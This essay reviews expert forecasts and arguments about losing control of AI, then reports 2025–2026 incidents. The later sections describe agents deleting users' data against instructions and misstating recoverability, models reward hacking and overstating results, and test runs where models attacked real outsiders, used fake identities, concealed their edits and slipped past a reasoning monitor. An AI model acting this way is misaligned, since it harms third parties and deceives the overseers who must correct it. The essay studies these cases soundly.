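
A larger dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington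 declined to suspend a related order.

The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the country might one day need autonomous weapons, but objected that current models were not reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models.

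## How soon and how suddenly: forecasts against the record

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about what models could do in 2026. Whether people might lose control of machines altogether depends on what later machines can do, when they arrive and how much warning people get. The AAAI panel gave no dates, but researchers did in several polls, which also give some idea of how typical the panel was.

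### Four polls

The oldest poll appears in a 1973 article by Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". One chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost every poll since.

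They also answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who replied thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". So the field had not always shared the 2009 panel's doubts about loss of control. The question had no time limit, though, so someone could call the risk substantial even if they didn't expect such machines for a century.

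In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of its summer workshop. The audience included the surviving participants of the original meeting, other prominent researchers and graduate students. In one poll, they voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% said more than 50 years away and 41% said never.

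Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel got very different answers from 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. (A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell it from a person in conversation.) An extra $100 billion of funding would have changed their dates by only a few years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing.

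The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the largest of the early polls, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups to name the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it existed. They then asked respondents to suppose that it existed, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. Finally, they asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be, with "existential catastrophe" as the worst of five options. In the table below, the dates and 30-year figures are medians, and the last column is an average.

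| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Far surpasses humans within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI society | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
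| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported in their summary that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is correct for the whole sample, but 42% of respondents came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence. The most cited authors, the group closest to the mainstream, put the chance at 21%, including 8% for an existential catastrophe. That 8% is still high for a group of senior technical researchers, and it is hard to reconcile with the "overall comfort" that the AAAI panel wanted to explain to the public.

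### Who answers and what they are asked

The main worry about Müller and Bostrom's poll is that people who thought the subject silly did not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. Two of these came from the most cited authors, who put the 50% date at 2025 on average, far earlier than their colleagues did. Two replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that the missing responses did not skew the poll toward early dates.

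Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a slightly reworded version of that question, asked of people attending a Harvard event on the subject before it began.

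The wording of the question matters almost as much. At Dartmouth in 2006, 19% of voters thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years. On the same day, 46% thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The gap is partly because people have to understand the brain before they can build such a simulation. But 41% answered "never" to the first question and only 14% to the second, most likely because "every aspect" made people think of things like emotion and consciousness.

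Respondents also criticized Müller and Bostrom's definition and questions in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One asked whether a separate program for each profession would count, in which case machines might already meet the definition. Tom Ziemke objected that two of the questions forced respondents to assume such machines existed, even if they doubted that they were possible.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, co-author of the softbot paper, asked fellows of AAAI when "superintelligence" would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied, 41% of those he asked: nobody said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni mistakenly thought this refuted Bostrom's use of the earlier poll. The most cited authors in that poll gave a 50% chance of a machine that could do most jobs by 2050, and only a 50% chance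 of anything far beyond that in the following 30 years. Someone with those views would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question.

He also took his results to mean that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, although he had asked only about dates. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

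*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers so far and the source of the 5% figure. The respondents in October 2023 were 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. Together they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. Other respondents, who answered a question about machines taking over every occupation, gave a 50% chance of that by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of those dates must be badly wrong.

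Researchers' dates have also moved in both directions. *Thousands of AI Authors* put the date by which AI could do every task 13 years earlier than a similar survey had a year before. In 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people who had taken part in a 2016 survey and found that their 50% date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

Polls from 2026 do not agree any better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The institute also requires the system to be affordable and on sale, which explains some of the twenty-year gap, but much of the rest probably reflects who took part.

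Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that predicted dates showed no sign of converging, and that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. On this evidence, a poll's median date fairly summarises opinion at the time but is a poor guide to the actual date. Some pollsters now ask researchers what they want to happen rather than when they expect it. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

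### Brooks's four children

Rodney Brooks made a forecast that is easier to check than most. In his 2008 *Spectrum* essay he named four abilities that any human-level AI would need, and said that building a machine with all of them might take 10 years or 100:

- recognising objects as well as a child of two
- using language as well as a child of four
- handling things as deftly as a child of six
- understanding other people as well as a child of eight

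Brooks (2018), in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, added that he wanted the machine's general competence judged by people who had spent a lot of time with both it and children of the right age, not by test scores. This standard is sensible, but it makes checking harder because most of the evidence is test scores.

Language is the clearest success. In 2008 Brooks wanted a machine that could hold a dialogue, cope with idioms, strange accents, noise and unfinished sentences, and correct a foreigner's grammar. Ordinary chatbots now do all of this. In 2018 he asked for more, such as following who is looking at whom when several people talk at once. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still found that language models lacked lasting memory of earlier conversations, and admitted that he had been too optimistic about when they would get it. The complaint is fair, since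 a four-year-old can remember the previous day, but it concerns memory more than language.

Object recognition is harder to score. Brooks's original example was a child who sees football boots for the first time and knows they are shoes, and machines can now do that. They are much worse at some other visual tasks that children do. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same tasks as 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The models did well at matching words and sentences to pictures, but every model scored at about chance when it had to identify which of two shapes was a rotated copy of another. The models also did better on fractions than on counting the objects in a picture, the opposite of what teachers would expect of children.

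High scores on other tests can hide this weakness. *BabyVision* (2026), another comparison with children, cites a score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a test of expert knowledge that includes pictures, but it also cites earlier work in which a model scored 42.9% on the same test without seeing the pictures. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after both studies and may do better.

Social understanding is somewhere in between. Brooks's example was a girl who sees her mother put chocolate in a drawer, then sees her brother take it, and knows that her mother will still expect to find it there. Tan and colleagues included short stories of this kind, and the larger models' answers resembled those of the more able children. However, these were multiple-choice questions about a few dozen stories. Brooks's idea of social understanding also included noticing what the people in a room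 want and helping without being asked, which requires a machine that is physically present.

Robots have most clearly fallen short in dexterity. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card and find a coin in a pocket by touch. Brooks wrote in January that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years, apart from suction grippers, and predicted that robots on sale would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In his update that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reported no solid demonstration of a robot that could help an old person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van into a house.

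Brooks has founded several robot companies and thinks little of the trend toward humanoid robots, so he is not neutral. But the companies that make humanoids largely agree with him. In December 2025, the chief technology officer of one of them, Agility Robotics, told *The Wall Street Journal* that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

### What the field missed

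Few respondents in these polls expected machines to learn to talk before they learned to tidy up, because few foresaw that neural networks would make talking possible. Most researchers had dropped neural networks by the 2000s, since other techniques worked better with the small data sets and slow computers of the time.

Müller and Bostrom began sending out their questionnaire a few weeks after the Toronto network's victory in 2012. They asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large data sets (36%), the three ingredients of the next decade's progress, were each chosen by fewer than half of respondents. About 18% chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim".

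Some researchers did expect computing power to drive progress, as Moravec had decades earlier. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, commented on the questionnaire that large data sets and growing processing power seemed to be accelerating progress, which he found "exciting and somewhat concerning". His tone was noticeably different from that of the 2009 report. Russell wrote that it was "time to grow up" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

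Other comments proved less accurate. Benjamin Kuipers warned that the most important factor was the "unknown unknowns", and gave the example of mathematics, where Gödel's theorem had unexpectedly blocked a programme that seemed unstoppable. He was right to expect a surprise, but it sped progress up instead of blocking it. Tom Dietterich, who had been on the AAAI panel, doubted there would be a market for machines that act on their own at human speed, and expected people to give them extremely limited permission to act. Companies now sell such agents in large numbers, and customers give them wide access.

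Brooks recalls that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision. By 2018 he had learned from this, and he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers about it. Both parts were correct, but he says he had no idea it would be large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

The mistake is understandable, because researchers knew how fast their own methods were improving and extrapolated from that. Their forecasts were therefore about those methods. The same problem applies to anyone in 2026 who is confident that current methods will, or won't, lead to human-level AI.

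### Gradual or explosive

Brooks expected machines to improve a little with each generation, while Vinge thought the decisive change might take only hours. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll mostly expected a slower change than Vinge did. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would far surpass people within two years of being able to do most jobs, and the most cited authors gave 5%.

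Recent progress has been very fast. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional would. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

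Jumps like these look more sudden than the underlying progress. A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so a steadily improving model scores close to zero until it reaches that range and close to full marks soon after it passes it. The AI Futures Project found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. People who follow the field closely could therefore predict this progress a year ahead, even though researchers a decade earlier had foreseen very little of it.

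So far the record fits Brooks's description better than Vinge's. Each model has been somewhat better than the last, and no single experiment has suddenly transformed the world. But Brooks found gradual change reassuring because it would give people time to adapt, and he was not picturing new generations of AI arriving a few months apart.

The record offers less evidence on Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that improve machines. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so part of that process exists, but it is still unclear whether they can supply the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.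 Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results show little about whether they can invent one.

This is good evidence that the loop was not closed in the autumn of 2026, but poor evidence that it will stay open, because Epoch tested only one research problem, and models have gone from 5% to nearly full marks on other hard tasks in little more than a year. Computers can now converse easily, which was McAllester's first milestone, but his "AI chain reaction" has not happened. An explosion of the kind Good described would begin only after machines could do this kind of research, so both his account and Brooks's would lead us to expect years of gradual progress first.

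### Which forecasts are settled

Some of the early forecasts have failed. In Michie's poll, 37 of the 62 answers put adult human intelligence in machines no more than fifty years away, but it had not arrived by 2022. The handful of voters at Dartmouth who expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence by 2016 were also wrong. The lower end of Brooks's range, ten years from 2008, was wrong too, because no machine had come close to combining his four abilities by 2018.

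The milestones that respondents at the 2009 conference were asked to date came sooner than they predicted, although AI Impacts had suspected them of optimism. Machines could pass a nine-year-old's exams well before the forecast date of 2030. The median respondent expected machines to pass the Turing test in 2040, but soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Brooks wrote that such programs went "way past the old comparisons" such as that test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though steered by a mathematician, came nineteen years before the date respondents gave for research of the highest rank.

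Nobody can yet judge the main forecasts. The most cited authors gave even odds for 2050, which is still 24 years away. Of the Dartmouth voters, 41% predicted "never", which can be disproved but not confirmed. The same is true of Hawkins's claim that runaway growth in intelligence will not happen. Vinge's and Brooks's forecasts can be checked sooner, because 2030 was the latest likely date Vinge gave for the singularity and the earliest Brooks gave for truly intelligent machines. If the singularity comes from such machines, both men can be right only if it happens in 2030.

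## Whether machines would do harm without hostile motives

Many sceptics thought people feared intelligent machines because robots in fiction resent their makers and want to rule. They argued that a real machine would have no such wish unless somebody built it in. Researchers who worried about the risk mostly agreed, but thought machines could do harm without it. Weld and Etzioni's softbot deleted files because its user wanted disk space, and Russell and Norvig's imaginary machine killed everyone to reduce suffering.

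Both sides could accept that a chess program has no hostile motives, but they disagreed about whether a very capable machine could cause great harm just by pursuing a badly stated goal.

### The case that harm needs a motive

John McCarthy (1995) argued in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* that human-like emotions do not come automatically with intelligence, which supports the sceptics. Engineers could make a robot panic, for instance by letting a number that represents fear control which thoughts come to its attention, but they would have to do this on purpose, and he advised against it. He also gave a warning that better supports the other side. In people, a subgoal can become detached from the goal it was meant to serve. He said that robots should not let this happen, but he did not explain how to prevent it.

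Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who worked at Facebook, later made a similar argument about the desire for power. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes him as saying that evolution gave people the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. LeCun knew the usual objection that a robot sent to fetch coffee might work out for itself that it must stop people from switching it off, but he replied that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out obvious safeguards.

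Omohundro's example of a chess program had already shown why the point about evolution is not enough. Money and computers are useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek them without having evolved to do so. LeCun's point about safeguards is a better reply, but it assumes engineers can foresee which safeguards they need.

In a 2008 *Spectrum* essay, Rodney Brooks asked whether machines would "decide to take over", as though a takeover required a decision. By 2017 he was more careful, and distinguished machines that actively dislike people, which he considered a Hollywood fantasy, from machines whose values merely differ from ours. He agreed that mild versions of the second problem exist. After someone buys an airline ticket, for example, every web page starts showing them advertisements for airline tickets. He blamed this on badly designed evaluation functions and saw no sign of great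 intelligence in it.

What he rejected was the combination of great capability and a foolish goal. The standard example is a machine that converts everything within reach into paper clips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Brooks thought no such program could exist in any version of the real world. His argument has three steps:

1. A program that could subvert human society would have to understand people very well.
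2. It would therefore understand what they had meant by the goal, and see the trouble it was causing them.
3. So it would not cause that trouble.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A con artist understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them. Suppose a machine chooses the action *a* with the highest score U(*a*), and can also predict how much people would approve of each action, V(*a*). A more intelligent machine will predict V more accurately, but this changes its choice only if U depends on V.

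Sceptics reasonably answer that engineers don't build a machine's understanding and its goals separately, and that they are trying to sell the result. The blogger Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argued that each new generation of AI has to be better than its rivals at doing what people mean, or researchers and customers will abandon it. Yampolskiy replied that a system can be better than its rivals without being good, as most software shows. Customers can also reward only the behaviour they notice.

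Brooks also argued against colleagues who wanted mathematical proofs that AI systems share human goals. He called such proofs a vain hope, because large teams working for years could not prove a program of 1,000 lines safe from hackers. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are much stronger than people and have desires of their own, without proving theorems about them. This is a fair defence of managing risk by experience. But horses do kill people, usually without malice, and their owners can manage the danger because horses don't plan ways to get past fences. Stuart Russell put the horse argument on a list of remarks he thought AI researchers would come to regret.

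Nobody could test Brooks's argument in 2017, when he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By 2025 some programs understood code and instructions well enough for researchers to test how a program behaved when it had good reason to know that people would object to its actions.

### Agents that destroyed their users' data

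In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, though he soon did. When he asked for an explanation, it replied that it had panicked.

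McCarthy used panic as an example of something a robot would not have unless engineers put it there, and Replit's engineers had not put it in their agent. The agent produces the kind of text that people write, and people tend to write that they panicked after deleting a database. Its claim that it panicked is therefore poor evidence of an emotion, and the deletion can be explained without one.

The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, told a Google coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. The agent had wrongly estimated the state of the world, which is the most ordinary of the textbook's three sources of risk.

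Both cases closely match the 1994 warning. In each, routine work led to lost files without any hostility. Weld and Etzioni's planner would probably have failed in the Google case too, because they assumed that every action has the effect its description gives. In the Replit case, somebody had stated the right limit, but only in English, and nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep live databases separate from the ones its agents work on. This separation is roughly the kind of built-in limit that Weld and Etzioni called for in 1994.

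Sceptics can fairly say that the harm was small, that Lemkin recovered his data, and that people also delete databases by accident. Neither agent resisted correction, although one kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop, until she reached the computer it was running on. These cases are good evidence that careless agents cause damage, but almost no evidence about large-scale loss of control.

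### Models that exploit how they are scored

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the scoring program has a flaw, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits it. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

A well-known early case fits Brooks's view. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players and never finished the race. The evaluation function was badly designed, and the program could not have misunderstood the race because it had no concept of one.

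In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, the model had to make a program run faster, and it tampered with the clock instead. METR wrote that such models showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked about it, so ignorance of users' wishes does not explain these newer cases.

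This is an example of the textbook's second source of risk, a wrong utility function, in a machine that could describe the error. It is also the clearest evidence against Brooks's third step, although the stakes were trivial.

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the setting. On a broader set of tasks, METR found it in fewer than 1% of o3's runs, perhaps because the model could not see the whole scoring program. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers don't want to pay for faked results. But Anthropic wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and again in September (Anthropic, 2026) that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

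That difficulty makes the evidence relevant to control. People discovered the tampered clock because the result was implausible. A more capable model could exploit flaws that its developers don't know about, and its scores would then look like real progress. It is still unknown whether a habit of gaming tests would carry over to decisions with serious consequences.

### An attack on real people in July 2026

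The most serious evidence comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of this test with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

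In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its intended limits, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

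Nobody had told the model not to deceive outsiders either. AISI explained that it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. The case illustrates the weakness of Weld and Etzioni's scheme, which does not cover harms missing from its list. It also challenges LeCun's point about safeguards, because AISI employs specialists to look for dangerous behaviour and was not careless in any ordinary sense, yet this safeguard became obvious only afterwards.

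Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it had been mistaken, Brooks's argument would still hold, because the machine would not have understood what it was doing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the original test. The model again gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) reported that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

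Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Three models and the same mistake

Anthropic had already found incidents of its own. In hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Some then attacked real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the error, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. In September it retracted that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

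Its researchers reran parts of the records with altered evidence, to see what would change the models' behaviour. Three models responded quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
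- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped. In most of the reruns, however, it kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

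Opus 4.7 behaved better when it had better information about what people wanted, much as Brooks would have predicted, but Mythos 5 hardly improved. The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, so a difference in intelligence does not explain why one stopped and the other continued.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task that had led up to it. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less well when a correct interpretation would have meant giving up. Brooks had not allowed for a machine that is able to understand something but reasons its way to a different conclusion.

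The textbook's third source of risk, that learning might gradually give a system unintended behaviour, is harder to judge from these incidents. Anthropic searched its training records and found examples of the same biased reasoning, but these examples did not become more common during training. It could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

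### What the sceptics can fairly answer

All these tests were artificial, because the evaluators had switched off safeguards that come with the public versions and had told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on a released model would have blocked its three main incidents. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach the internet, which makes the low count less reassuring.

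The damage was also limited, though only the AISI incident caused no harm. In Anthropic's cases, a real company lost records, and Mythos 5 got into a security firm's database.

The best reply is that newer models behave better. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which supports Kruel's expectation that developers will correct what their customers and critics dislike. A 30% rate is still high, but in every such case the newer models had first stated that the setting was simulated, which was true in this test.

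AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the models also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. If awareness explains it, the models might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. AISI has described misalignment tests as still at an early stage, because they must establish what a model *will* do given the chance, which is much harder than establishing what it can do.

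### How far this is from loss of control

None of these models showed any wish to rule. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to escape oversight, so the sceptics' claim about motives has held up well. But the sceptics found that claim reassuring, and the AISI incident shows that a model can deceive people and attack strangers without a hostile motive.

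The incidents include a small example of the resource-seeking Omohundro had predicted. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. No model showed signs of resisting being switched off or trying to protect its goal. At AISI, no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and staff ended every run within about an hour of discovering the problem. One agent did leave public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

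Brooks's claim was about a program able to subvert human society, and it cannot be tested because no such program exists. He dismissed the danger on the grounds that the program's understanding would prevent the harm, but understanding has already failed to prevent harm in weaker systems. That does not make a catastrophe likely, because large-scale loss of control also requires machines that people cannot stop after noticing a problem.

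Detection may be the weaker point. The AISI agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse. Anthropic later tested several automatic monitors on its own incidents, and some caught Mythos 5 reliably. One kind, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, missed it because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

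## Whether it was too early to act

By 1972, some AI researchers accepted that people might lose control of intelligent machines but thought that work on the problem should wait. Some researchers still held this position forty years later. It is harder to argue against than a flat denial of the risk, because someone who holds it can agree with every warning and still think it is too early to act.

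### The Serbelloni meeting

In June 1972 ten men met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. Donald Michie organised the meeting and gave the guests the survey he later sent to other computer scientists. The guests included John McCarthy and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. The only guest from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor".

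Powell found an unpublished outline of the discussion by one of the participants, Cordell Green of Stanford. The risks he recorded include these:

- People might lose freedom by handing decisions over to machines.
- They might lose control of complex systems because they could not understand them.
- Automatic networks that run cities might disregard human values.
- Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or help elected governments to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens.
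- Countries might compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

Thirty-seven years before the AAAI panel, the group had identified lack of understanding as a cause of losing control. The panel's chairs barely mentioned it.

The group also discussed remedies. Some were political, such as having the state monitor access to large databases, but most were technical, such as research on programs that could understand other programs. However, the statement they all signed contained no commitments. They agreed that computing was already having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour was unsure that the time was right.

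### Were they sincere?

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". She argues in part that the group speculated freely when it suited them. McCarthy wrote in the speech he planned for the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did then. So he was confident about a distant benefit while calling it too early to discuss distant harms.

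The other part is about funding. In April 1971 Michie told the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted the meeting, that the meeting would deal with threats such as unemployment and military dangers. His working title referred to the "social responsibility" of researchers. By June 1972 the title referred only to "social implications", and the agenda covered benefits as well as risks. In between, Michie learned that James Lighthill's report to the British research council would probably lead the council to move funding away from laboratories like his.

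The point about McCarthy is convincing, although it shows inconsistency more than bad faith. He seems to have sincerely believed that AI would help solve the problems it raised, and Powell accepts that this belief shaped his view. The point about money is weaker. The dates fit, but Powell writes only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. If fear for their funding explains why the group dropped the subject, it is odd that Michie, who had more to lose than anyone else at the villa, was the one who didn't want to wait. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year follow-up study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little interest. He tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and proposed a course for Edinburgh undergraduates.

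"Too early" can mean that nobody yet knows what the dangers are, or that nobody yet knows what to do about them. The group disproved the first claim by listing the dangers in less than a week. The second is more defensible because, as Powell points out, many of the predicted harms came about through neural networks, which the group had not considered. A program built in the 1970s to understand other programs would have read explicit rules, so it would have been little help with a neural network's billions of numerical weights.

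Other useful steps did not depend on the technology. William Olson, the director of the villa, wrote that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie could have invited some in 1972, and he later tried to involve a historian and a Labour politician.

The meeting was soon forgotten. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who wrote a large history of the field, later said that McCarthy had refused to attend because it was too soon for speculation, but he was there as an expert speaker. Boden took part in both later efforts: she belonged to the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and helped write the British principles of 2010.

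### Ten years ahead, and robots as tools

By the 2000s some roboticists were explicitly excluding topics they thought it was too early to discuss. Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) covered weapons, but it looked only ten years ahead because he thought nobody could reasonably foresee more from the robots of the day. He called it premature to study robots with consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity, so he left out the question of whether robots deserve rights.

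Leaving out consciousness mattered little for the problem of control, since a machine can do harm without it. Veruggio expected that within a few years people would be living with robots whose growing autonomy made them unpredictable even to their designers. He recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever they could not guarantee it would behave correctly. He also wanted every robot to have an identification number and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. These ideas still make sense. In the British test of July 2026, an AI agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, and the obvious protection against that is a record the agent cannot alter.

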